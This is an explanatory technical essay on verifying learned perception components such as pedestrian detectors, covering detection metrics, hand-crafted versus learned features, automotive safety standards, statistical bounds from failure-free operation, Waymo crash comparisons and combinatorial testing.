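# Verifying learned perception components in safety-critical systems

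## What changes for verification when features are learned

A perception component turns sensor data into statements about the world, such as "pedestrian, 30 metres ahead". Engineers increasingly use deep networks to build these components for cars, aircraft and medical devices. A deep network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program gives the network labelled examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the labels.

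Verification means showing that a component meets its requirements before anyone's safety depends on it. With ordinary software, engineers write down what the program must do, check the code against that document and test it. No complete version of that document exists for a trained network, and engineers can learn very little from reading its weights. They therefore have to argue for its safety mostly from data and tests, and they disagree about which data and tests are good enough.

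Early pedestrian detectors used hand-crafted features, which are image measurements that engineers designed, such as the direction of edges. Later detectors use learned features, which a network acquired in training and nobody specified.

### Detection and its errors

A classifier gives one label to a whole image ("car" or "no car"). A detector has to find each object, draw a box around it and attach a confidence score. It can miss a real pedestrian (a false negative) or report one who is not there (a false alarm). Engineers set a threshold on the score, and lowering it reduces misses but increases false alarms. In an automatic emergency brake, a miss can kill the pedestrian, while a false alarm can make the car brake hard in front of following traffic.

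Counting either error requires a rule for when a box is right. The usual rule uses an overlap score, intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{\text{area of } A\cap B}{\text{area of } A\cup B}$$

Here A is the detector's box and B is the box that a human annotator drew. Suppose both boxes are 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box is 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the score is 0.6. At 20 pixels off, it falls to 0.33. Many benchmarks use 0.5 as the threshold for accepting a box, a convention with no safety reasoning behind it. A box around exactly the upper half of a pedestrian scores 0.5, so raising the threshold slightly turns the same output from a success into a miss plus a false alarm.

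Researchers usually report average precision, which combines precision (the share of reported boxes that are right) and recall (the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds) over all thresholds. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, object that such averages ignore what matters for safety. A car travelling at 30 km/h does not need to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away, yet a miss there counts as much as a miss directly in front of the car. They argue that this makes the detector look worse than it is. A detector can also look better than it is when many harmless successes outweigh a few dangerous misses.

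### A detector with hand-crafted features

*Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (Dalal and Triggs, 2005) introduced a detector that became a standard starting point. A window of 64 by 128 pixels slides over the image at several scales. At every pixel, the program computes the gradient, which is the direction and strength of the change in brightness. It divides the window into cells of 8 by 8 pixels and, for each cell, tallies the gradients into nine bins by direction. It then groups the cells into overlapping blocks of two by two and rescales each block, so that a dim scene and a bright one give similar numbers. The 7 × 15 blocks, with 4 cells each and 9 bins per cell, give a list of 3,780 numbers called the histogram of oriented gradients, or HOG.

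A linear classifier multiplies each of the 3,780 numbers by a weight, adds up the products and reports a pedestrian if the sum exceeds a threshold. Dalal and Triggs varied each stage of the computation and found that fine direction bins, fairly coarse cells and good contrast normalisation all mattered. The detector separated people from background almost perfectly on the older MIT pedestrian database, so Dalal and Triggs assembled a harder one with more than 1,800 annotated people.

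In a person detector with hand-designed edge features, each feature is a number with a plain meaning, such as "strength of near-vertical edges at the left shoulder", and each weight applies to one feature. An engineer can draw the weights as a picture and look for the outline of a head and shoulders, or take one wrong decision and list which edges contributed most to the score. The engineer can also work out in advance what the features discard, such as the overall brightness of the scene.

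The weights, however, came from training. An algorithm called a support vector machine computed the weights that best separated the example images with people from those without, so no engineer decided how much an edge at the left shoulder should count.

### A detector with learned features

A convolutional network replaces the HOG stage. Its first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and records how strongly each one responds at each position. The next layer does the same to those responses, and so on through many layers. The final layers output candidate boxes with scores, and a short conventional program removes duplicates. Training adjusts the filters and the final layers together to reduce the loss, a single number that measures the mismatch between the outputs and the annotators' boxes.

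*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) describes how the tedious work of designing features limited progress in computer vision, speech recognition and text processing until networks learned the features directly from the input. But a state-of-the-art network may have hundreds of millions of weights, while the HOG classifier has fewer than four thousand.

An engineer can inspect all of those weights and every intermediate response, but doesn't know what they mean. Filters in the first layer often resemble edge or colour detectors, but deeper ones rarely match anything that has a name. According to Willers and colleagues at Bosch, this obstructs established safety methods such as fault tree analysis, in which engineers trace a hazard back to the component failures that could cause it. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) add in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that retraining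 a network on slightly different data can change its internal structure arbitrarily. Whatever an engineer had worked out about the old version may not hold for the new one.

### How far the older detectors were verifiable

Engineers probably could not verify hand-crafted detectors either, even before they adopted networks. The best evidence is *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues, 2015), which investigated why a HOG detector had reported a car, with a high score, in a patch of sea water.

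Their method turns a list of HOG numbers back into a picture. They learned two matched sets of building blocks from millions of image patches, one of small images and one of the corresponding HOG values. To invert a new list of HOG numbers, the program finds the mix of HOG blocks that reproduces it, then applies the same mix to the image blocks. The reconstruction of the sea water looked like a car. They also reconstructed the highest-scoring false alarms of a well-known HOG-based detector, the deformable parts model, on a public test set. The reconstructions of false "person", "chair" and "car" detections all looked like the objects the detector had reported, although the photographs showed other things, such as cherries in one "person" detection.

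They concluded that the features caused these errors, and that neither more data nor a better learning algorithm was likely to remove them. To test this, they asked people to do the classifier's job. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, looked at reconstructions from about 5,000 windows per category, with 25 people judging each window. The workers tied with the detector on cars and did slightly better on chairs and slightly worse on people. When they saw the original photographs of the chair windows, they were nearly perfect. So the photographs contained information that the HOG stage had discarded.

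A smaller result in the same study is more relevant to inspection. Researchers usually examined HOG features as diagrams of short, oriented strokes. When asked which of twenty categories such a diagram showed, workers were right 19% of the time and MIT doctoral students in computer vision 23%. With the new reconstructions, untrained workers were right 38% of the time. For the category "person", the three figures were 30%, 38% and 68%, respectively. The students knew how each number in the features was computed, but they usually could not identify the object from the diagram.

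Vondrick and colleagues selected the top-scoring false alarms, so their study gives no estimate of how many errors the features cause overall. It also gives no information about misses, which matter more for pedestrians. Still, its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the old detectors were strictly verifiable, because engineers could read them and still did not foresee the cherries. Hand-crafted features such as HOG do stay the same whatever the training data, so a finding about their blind spots remains true after retraining. A similar finding about learned features may no longer hold once the network is retrained. The inversion method also works on networks, but it recovered only blurred shapes and colours from the last convolutional layer of one.

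### The missing specification

Neither kind of detector has a specification that gives the right output for every image. Even the small HOG window, in greyscale with 256 levels, allows about 10 to the power of 19,728 different images, and a specification over pixels would have to sort all of them into "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". Nobody can write such a rule, and if someone could, the rule would itself be the detector and no training would be needed. Salay and colleagues cite psychological evidence that people define everyday categories using examples as well as rules.

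Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, explain why a training set cannot substitute for a specification. A specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs, including untried ones, whereas a training set covers only its own members and may not be representative of the rest. Dangerous situations are also rare, so even a representative set contains few of them. Good results on the training set prove little, because training has already fitted the network to those examples.

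Engineers can still write some specifications. "Identify pedestrians" is a usable requirement at the level of the whole car, and they can trace it to the hazard of hitting someone. They can also specify properties of the data and write partial rules. For example, Salay and colleagues suggest the rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall. Such a rule lets a program discard some false alarms but doesn't help it find pedestrians it has missed.

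The most important partial specification is the operational design domain, the stated conditions (roads, weather, light, speeds) in which a system has to work. Engineers use it to decide what data to collect and what to test. Willers and colleagues recommend listing the relevant factors, including sensor ageing and tolerances in how the camera is mounted, and then checking that the data contain them in suitable proportions. They also warn that people describe a scene in terms of rain, dusk and parked vans, while a network computes with pixel values, so two scenes that fit the same description can differ in ways that change the output. Even a complete list of conditions would therefore not fully describe the inputs.

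### Requirements based on human performance

One way around the missing rule is to use people as the reference. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, require that if a change to an image does not affect human judgement, it should not affect the component either. To make this checkable they need a measure of how much an image has changed to the human eye. They take an existing measure of perceived image quality, VIF, and define the visual change as

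$$\Delta_v = 1-\text{VIF}$$

with $\Delta_v$ set to 0 when the change is invisible or improves the picture. Two kinds of requirement follow. Correctness-preservation demands that accuracy on changed images be at least as high as on the originals, for all changes up to a limit $t_c$. Prediction-preservation demands that the component keep giving the same answer up to a limit $t_p$, whether or not that answer is right. The second kind needs no labels.

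Each limit is the amount of image change at which human performance drops by a statistically significant margin. Hu and colleagues set the limits from an experiment in which about 2,000 participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and decided whether it contained a car. The experiment covered eight kinds of change, including frost, defocus blur and noise, with 1,000 image pairs for each kind and five people per image. For frost, the limits were 0.84 for correctness and 0.91 for prediction.

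They then checked ResNet50, a widely used classification network, under Gaussian noise, and it failed both requirements. The estimated loss of accuracy was 0.0045 with a standard deviation of 0.0061, so the data are compatible with no loss. The network failed because the test requires engineers to show with 95% confidence that accuracy does not fall. Failing therefore means only that the network was not shown to meet the requirement. That standard of proof seems right for a safety requirement.

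This requirement replaces only part of a specification, because it compares a component with itself. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a classifier satisfies correctness-preservation even though it gets only one third of the original images and one third of the altered ones right. A detector that misses wheelchair users in perfect weather could also satisfy it. The limits are specific to one task and one source of images. For frost, the correctness limit fell from 0.84 to 0.61 when the experiment used a collection of much smaller images. The experiment covered only the classification of cars in single images, so someone would have to repeat it for pedestrians and for detection.

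### ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

ISO 26262, the older of the two car safety standards that matter here, assumes that a specification exists. It covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems. Engineers identify the hazards, grade them from A to D by risk, and derive safety requirements. They then refine these requirements down to individual software units, checking the result of each step against the step above. The grade determines how strongly the standard recommends each method.

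Salay and colleagues judged that about 40% of the 34 techniques that apply to single software units had no meaning for a trained component. For example, a rule against using one variable name for two purposes has nothing to apply to in a network. Structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have run, is only slightly more useful. A single image runs practically every line of a network's code, so full coverage is easy to reach and shows almost nothing. (Some researchers count active neurons instead, a measure called neuron coverage.) Borg and colleagues heard similar complaints in workshops with automotive experts in Sweden.

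Salay and Czarnecki later estimated which missing property rules out the most verification and testing methods in the standard. They scored the methods, giving highly recommended ones double weight, and calculated the share that would remain usable.

| Situation | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but engineers can interpret the component | 50% | 52% |
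| Specification exists, but engineers cannot interpret the component | 26% | 97% |

The shares rest on the two researchers' judgement of each method, and the table leaves out methods with both problems, such as a pedestrian network. A HOG detector also fits roughly in the first row. That supports Nolte, Salem and colleagues, who argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) that machine learning gets too much of the blame. They attribute much of the difficulty to the open world, because developers cannot foresee every situation on a public road, whatever technique they use. They accept, though, that opacity and sensitivity to small input changes are specific to AI models. ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on AI in road vehicles, defines these models as constructs that human knowledge does not completely define.

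A missed pedestrian often involves no malfunction in the sense of ISO 26262. The camera and processor work and the code runs as written, but the network does not detect the pedestrian. The second standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses such cases. It covers hazards from insufficient specification or performance, lists the inability to perceive the environment correctly among the causes, and notes that these causes are particularly relevant to machine learning.

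ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by two questions: whether the developers know of the scenario, and whether the system behaves hazardously in it.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

A pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road is an Area 2 scenario if the detector has already missed such pedestrians in tests. Engineers can then improve the detector, add a sensor or forbid the function at night, and test again until the scenario moves to Area 1. Area 3 contains the failure modes that nobody has noticed yet. Engineers can shrink it by searching, since each discovery moves a scenario into Area 2, but they cannot list what remains. To follow the standard, they must still evaluate the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios, which is the risk left after they have treated every known problem.

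### Five views on what to do

Some engineers want to estimate how often the component will fail by counting its failures over enough driving, flying or clinical use. Others prefer to test every combination of listed conditions, or to prove that a property holds for every input within set bounds. Advocates of synthetic data would use a simulator or generative model to produce the rare cases that recordings lack. Another approach is to design an architecture that makes fewer dangerous errors and add a monitor that flags doubtful outputs during operation. Those who write safety arguments expect no single method to be enough, so they combine evidence from several into a structured claim that the system is acceptably safe.

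## Counting failures in operation

A reliability claim is about how often a system will fail, such as how many pedestrians a detector will miss in a million encounters or how many hours a car will drive before it hits someone. Advocates of counting argue that the only direct evidence for such a claim is a count of failures. Engineers use the component in real operation, record every failure and work out what failure rate the record supports.

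Counting failures suits learned features because it treats the component as a black box. Nobody has to interpret weights or write a specification for every image, as long as someone can tell afterwards whether each output was right. Counting can also pick up failure modes nobody thought of. If a detector misses people carrying surfboards, the count includes those misses in proportion to how often such people appear on the road, even if no engineer listed surfboards as a test condition.

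A trained network can have a probability of failure even though it normally gives the same output whenever it receives the same pixels. Butler and Finelli explain why in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Software is either right or wrong on a given input, but its inputs come unpredictably from the outside world, so its failures occur at random.

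The failure rate depends on the operational profile, which is how often each condition occurs in actual use. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night. In a delivery van that encounters 90% of its pedestrians by day, the detector will miss 1.9% of them overall. In a taxi that encounters half of its pedestrians at night, the same detector will miss 5.5%. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) calls it meaningless to test a network without considering where it will operate.

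### The bound after a run without failures

Suppose a component gets through n independent trials without a failure, and p is its unknown probability of failing on each one. The probability of such a clean run is (1 − p) to the power n. By convention, statisticians reject every value of p that would make the clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value left is the upper bound at 95% confidence:

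$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For a system that runs continuously, failures are counted per hour instead of per trial, and t hours without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 3/t on the hourly failure rate. A target of one failure in 100 million hours therefore needs 300 million failure-free hours. One car would have to drive nonstop for about 34,000 years, and 10,000 cars driving two hours a day would take 41 years. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same figure of 300 million hours, and 460 million for 99% confidence.

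The 95% describes how reliable the test is, meaning that a component exactly at the limit would pass by luck one time in twenty. The calculation still works after a single failure, but the bound rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

Less demanding targets are feasible to verify. A hospital that would accept one wrong classification in 10,000 scans needs 30,000 scans without an error. The obstacle is often the expense of labelling the scans, since Li and colleagues point out that some need a biopsy to settle the diagnosis. Their method chooses which scans to label so that the outputs of the network's last hidden layer have a similar distribution in the sample and in the whole collection. In their experiments, it needed about half as many labels as random sampling to estimate accuracy with the same precision. That saving is useful to a hospital but makes little difference to a target of 300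 million hours.

### Life testing and its limits

Butler and Finelli of NASA considered an even stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, which corresponds to an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures. In a life test, engineers run several copies of a system under operating conditions and wait for failures. For a system that just meets this requirement, the expected wait for the first failure is 10¹⁰ hours divided by the number of copies.

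| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even these figures are optimistic, because one failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate. By the 3/n rule, 10,000 copies would have to run for about 342 years without a failure to give 95% confidence. Butler and Finelli add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant system. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the bugs already found and repaired, would not shorten testing enough.

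Engineers can copy a perception network cheaply and replay recorded video through the copies on thousands of processors at once. But replaying the same recording doesn't test the network on any new pedestrians, so the number of different recordings still limits the test.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar limit using Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, which states how plausible each failure rate seems before the test, and revises it in the light of the results. If the prior treats all rates as equally plausible, then after t₀ hours without a failure the probability of surviving another t hours is

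$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

A system that has run for 10,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 10,000 without failure. Claiming much more from the same test requires good reason to have trusted the system before the test began.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, estimated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the United States rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. Estimating a rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the shorter distance and 400 years to cover the longer one.

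### Adding prior evidence

Engineers usually know something about a component before they start counting failures, and using that knowledge could shorten the test. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires them to assign a probability to every possible failure rate before the test. Few assessors could justify probabilities that detailed, and when failures are rare, the details they invent can determine the result.

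Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is at most one in a billion hours". Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leaves the assessor least confident after the test. Write θ for the assessor's initial confidence, ε for the rate in the statement and b for the higher rate that the test has to rule out. The least favourable prior puts the whole of θ at ε, the worst rate that still fits the assessor's belief. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above b, where the component is too unreliable but has the best chance of passing by luck. After t hours without a failure, the confidence that the rate is no higher than b is at least

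$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon t}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon t}+(1-\theta)e^{-bt}}$$

If the target b is one failure in 100 million hours, an assessor who starts with the 90% statement above reaches 95% confidence after about 83 million hours, instead of the 300 million required by the plain 3/n rule. An assessor who starts only 50% sure needs about 327 million hours. The method therefore saves testing only if the assessor begins with strong evidence.

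Ladkin and Littlewood mention a method that combines operating history with evidence that a program contains no faults. For a conventional program, that evidence might come from careful design and review. The method seems unusable for a pedestrian detector, because its developers expect it to get some images wrong.

Dong, Huang and colleagues had earlier proposed a Bayesian way to combine knowledge about components with road-test data, but they acknowledge that this work did not explain where to get the knowledge. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), they propose to take it from robustness tests. They estimate what share of slightly altered inputs around known examples the network misclassifies, then weight the results by the operational profile to get a probability of misclassification per input. This is a reasonable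 source of prior evidence, but an error in the profile will make the prior wrong.

### A separate estimate for each situation

A single overall failure rate can hide a dangerous weakness. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, therefore divide the operational design domain into situations, such as "rain, night", and keep a separate estimate for each. If the component has succeeded r times and failed s times in a situation, they calculate

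$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2},\qquad E=b+\frac{u}{2}$$

Here b is the belief that the component will succeed, u is the uncertainty and E is the expected success rate. With no data, u is 1 and E is 0.5. As results accumulate, u shrinks towards zero and E approaches the observed success rate.

Sometimes the system cannot determine with certainty which situation it is in. If a failure occurs when rain is 80% likely, the method adds 0.8 of a failure to the rain count and 0.2 to the dry count. The overall estimate weights each situation by how often it occurs.

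Herd and colleagues trained YOLOv12, an object detector, on BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 annotated driving images. They then counted the people it found and missed in a separate set of 10,000 images.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
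| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

The pooled estimate does not show the problem in fog. When Herd and colleagues weighted the separate estimates by how often each situation occurs, they got the same overall success rate, 0.653, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty. They explain that pooling hides both the shortage of data on rare situations and the uncertainty in those frequencies.

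They say the detector seems adequate in fog at dawn or dusk but needs more testing there. Their data support a harsher judgement. If the 22 people were independent trials, a 95% interval for the success rate would run from about 0.10 to 0.44, well below the rate in clear daylight. However, several of the 22 may have appeared in the same image, behind the same patch of fog, and the method would still count them separately.

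Herd and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Like average precision, the method counts every miss equally, however close the pedestrian is. Failures may also cluster within a situation, for example among people in dark clothes at night. Engineers could define narrower situations, but just ten conditions with three values each give 59,049 combinations, most of which would have little or no data. The overall estimate also leaves out conditions that nobody has defined or encountered.

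### Why video frames are not independent trials

The 3/n rule assumes that trials are independent and that each has the same probability of failure. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next.

Suppose a camera takes ten frames per second and a car passes 40 pedestrians, each visible for five seconds. The detector finds all of them in all 2,000 frames. If an engineer counts each frame as a trial, the upper bound on the miss rate is 0.15%. If each pedestrian counts as one trial, it is about 7.5%, fifty times higher. A formula from survey statistics gives a value between these extremes:

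$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

In this formula, n is the number of frames, m is the number of frames per pedestrian and ρ is the correlation between results for the same pedestrian. With a correlation of 0.9, the 2,000 frames provide about as much information about the miss rate as 44 independent ones. Even results for different pedestrians are not fully independent if the car passes all of them on the same foggy evening.

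Ladkin and Littlewood apply a stricter standard to an operating system, counting the whole run from start-up to shut-down as one trial, with every input in its exact order and timing. By that standard, a log of 100 million hours may contain far fewer trials than it seems. A perception component that tracks objects over time also carries information from one frame to the next, so its output can depend on earlier parts of the drive.

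### When the conditions or the software change

The mathematics also requires future inputs to have the same distribution as past ones. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the match must be exact, because even a rare new input can cause failures. Hidden dependencies make this hard to check. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a program whose developers were sure that it did not rely on GPS signals. When assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

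Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reject failure rates for most software. In one of their examples, a program that cannot handle 29 February starts on 1 March 2016. It would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure, then failed on 29 February 2020. They also point out that running a million copies for one hour each does not show that any copy will work for two hours. Similarly, a large fleet of new cars could drive a huge number of miles in one summer without encountering snow or a worn sensor.

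These examples are objections to careless counting, and driving a fleet through several winters addresses some of them. But streets keep changing, and engineers cannot tell from failures counted in past traffic how a detector will handle a new kind of scooter. They have to argue separately that future conditions will be similar enough.

An accurate count also requires noticing every failure. Crashes are hard to overlook, but a detector's failure to see a pedestrian who stays on the pavement has no obvious effect. To find such failures, engineers can run the detector in shadow mode, where its outputs do not control the car, and compare those outputs with human labels or another sensor. If the other sensor misses the same pedestrian, comparing the two will not reveal the failure, and it will not be counted.

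Software updates weaken the evidence further. Daniels and Tudor say that engineers must restart the count after any change unless they can justify keeping the old data. They would also restart it after any failure, which is stricter than the mathematics requires, since the 4.7/n bound allows for one failure. There is a strong case for restarting after retraining, which can change a network unpredictably. But discarding all earlier results would waste information if the old and new versions behave alike on most inputs. CUBICS, by contrast, gives old observations full weight indefinitely, which Herd and colleagues list as a weakness.

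### Waymo's crash rate

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, now has enough mileage to make some of these calculations practical. On 24 September, Waymo (2026) announced a comparison with human drivers covering 271.3 million driverless miles in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta up to the end of June 2026. According to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), the cars were in 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That rate is 82% lower, and the rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95% lower.

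Waymo's data page shows 95% intervals as error bars, which can be roughly checked using the published figures. The injury rate corresponds to about 182 crashes. Chance variation in a count that size gives a range of 0.58 to 0.78 crashes per million miles, or 79% to 85% below the human benchmark. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than expected, which implies about 3 instead of 58. The range for that reduction is 85% to 99%. Neither range includes uncertainty in the human benchmark, so the true uncertainty is larger.

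The human benchmark is difficult to construct. In an earlier Waymo study covering 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues built theirs from state mileage figures and police-reported crashes. But automated-car companies have to report minor incidents that ordinary drivers might never mention to the police. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) addressed this by judging which incidents a reasonable person would have reported, and found that only 22% of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles met that standard.

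On that basis, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. Results differed by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small (ConsumerAffairs, *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*).

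Critics also question how far the results apply elsewhere. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. TechSpot mentions that speeds are low on many of these streets and that the benchmark is an average driver. That average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so it is easier to beat than a careful driver. Still, the two comparisons together are good evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in most of the places they serve.

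Failure counts from operation are weaker evidence about deaths than about injury crashes, especially for any one version of the software. El Español reports that Waymo adds about 50 million miles per quarter. If Waymo replaced its software every quarter and ignored older data, even a quarter without a death would give an upper bound of 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. For injury crashes, 50 million miles would be plenty, because human drivers would have about 190 of them over that distance.

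None of these figures is a failure rate for Waymo's perception component. The YOLOv12 detector missed about 35% of the annotated people in BDD100K, but a car using it would hit a smaller share of pedestrians because the detector might find a missed person a few frames later, another sensor might detect them, and most pedestrians never step in front of the car.

A crash can also happen when perception works correctly. A fatal crash in September 2025 began when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Other cases are harder to classify. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a crash behind one of Waymo's recalls, in which a car stopped for a traffic officer, lost sight of the officer behind other vehicles and moved forward into a collision. This could be counted as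 a perception failure, because the camera's view was blocked, or as a failure to remember the instruction to stop. To estimate how often perception itself fails, engineers would have to examine the recordings and also count the misses that caused no harm.

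## Testing every combination of conditions, and proof for every input

Counting failures gives no information about conditions that did not occur during the count. Some engineers therefore prefer to decide in advance which conditions a component must handle, and then check all of them. If the cases are few enough to list, they can test every one. If not, they can try to prove mathematically that every input in a given range produces an acceptable output. Both methods require an exact definition of what must be covered, which is hard to give for camera images.

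### Software with few enough inputs

Some programs can be tested on every possible input. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, considers a program that takes three 8-bit integers and three flags. Each integer has 256 possible values and each flag has two, so there are 2²⁷, or 134,217,728, possible inputs. Ashmore's test environment ran 320 tests per second on each processor core. He estimates that a computer with 32 cores could test every input within 24 hours, though at that rate it would need less than four.

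Testing every input avoids the problems of sampling. Engineers need no operational profile, because a program that passes on every input will pass however often each one occurs. They must still assume that the requirements are right, that the test computer behaves like the one in service, and that the program carries no hidden information from one input to the next.

Most of Ashmore's testing time went into checking the program's outputs against those of an executable specification. Without that check, each core could run about a million cases per second. A pedestrian detector has no executable specification, so people would have to label the images.

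There are far too many possible images to test every one. With 256 brightness levels, there are 2⁷² possible greyscale images of just 3 by 3 pixels. Testing them all at 320 per second on each of 32 cores would take about 15 billion years.

Exhaustive testing may still suit small programs that work alongside the network. Ashmore suggests it for a monitor that puts a machine into a safe state under certain conditions. If only a few million inputs meet those conditions, engineers can test them all to find out whether the monitor ever fails to act. They would have to assess unnecessary shutdowns separately.

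### Covering combinations of conditions

Engineers can describe scenes by their conditions and test combinations of those, which makes the number of cases manageable for images. Suppose they choose ten conditions for a pedestrian detector, such as weather, time of day, clothing and occlusion, and give each four values. Weather might be clear, rainy, foggy or snowy. This gives 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations of all ten conditions.

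Pairwise coverage takes fewer tests than covering every combination. It requires every pair of values from two different conditions, such as "foggy" and "dark clothes", to occur in at least one test. There are 45 ways to choose two conditions and 16 pairs of values for each choice, which makes 720 pairs. Each test sets all ten conditions and so covers 45 pairs, which means engineers need at least 16 tests. They need a few more than that, because 16 tests can cover every pair for at most five conditions with four values each.

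One image per combination is not enough, because scenes that fit the same description can give different results. By the 3/n rule, engineers need 300 independent images of a combination without a failure to be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most 1%.

| What the tests cover | Combinations to cover | Minimum number of tests | Minimum images, with 300 per combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 40 | 4 | 1,200 |
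| Pairs | 720 | 16 | 4,800 |
| Triples | 7,680 | 64 | 19,200 |
| Sets of six | 860,160 | 4,096 | 1,228,800 |
| All ten conditions | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 314,572,800 |

Pairwise coverage reduces the requirement from about 315 million images to 4,800, but it leaves most combinations untested. Any three conditions have 64 possible combinations of values, and 16 tests can include at most 16 of them. Engineers can cover more combinations without extra images by varying the other eight conditions across the 300 images for each pair, instead of photographing the same 16 kinds of scene 300 times each.

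The 95% confidence also applies to each pair separately. If the detector failed on exactly 1% of the images for every pair, about 35 of the 720 pairs would be expected to pass by chance. With a simple correction, 95% confidence in all 720 bounds together requires about 950 images per pair, or at least 15,000 in total, even for a limit as lenient as 1%.

### How many conditions a failure needs

Pairwise testing makes sense if failures rarely depend on more than two conditions. The best-known evidence comes from work for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) used failure reports for medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database system to work out how many conditions had to coincide to trigger each failure. One or two conditions were enough for 97%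 of the failures in the medical devices, 93% in the NASA system, 76% in the browser and 70% in the server. No failure needed more than six.

Failures in conventional code usually depend on only a few factors. A simple explanation is that programmers write branches such as "if the pressure is low and the pump is off", and few branches combine many conditions. The figures may also slightly understate the share of failures that need many factors at once, because they include only failures that someone noticed and diagnosed, and failures that need many factors are rarer and harder to diagnose.

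A network adds up many weak signals rather than having a separate branch for fog or dark clothes, so several slightly unfavourable conditions can together push a score below the threshold. Suppose a detector gives a pedestrian a score of 0.90 in ideal conditions, each unfavourable condition takes off 0.06, and the threshold is 0.50. The detector then misses the pedestrian only if at least seven of the ten conditions are unfavourable. If one of the four values of each condition is unfavourable, a typical test includes two or three unfavourable conditions, and a small pairwise test set will probably include no test with seven. The tests would then all pass, and engineers would notice the problem only if they also looked at the scores, which fall as conditions get worse.

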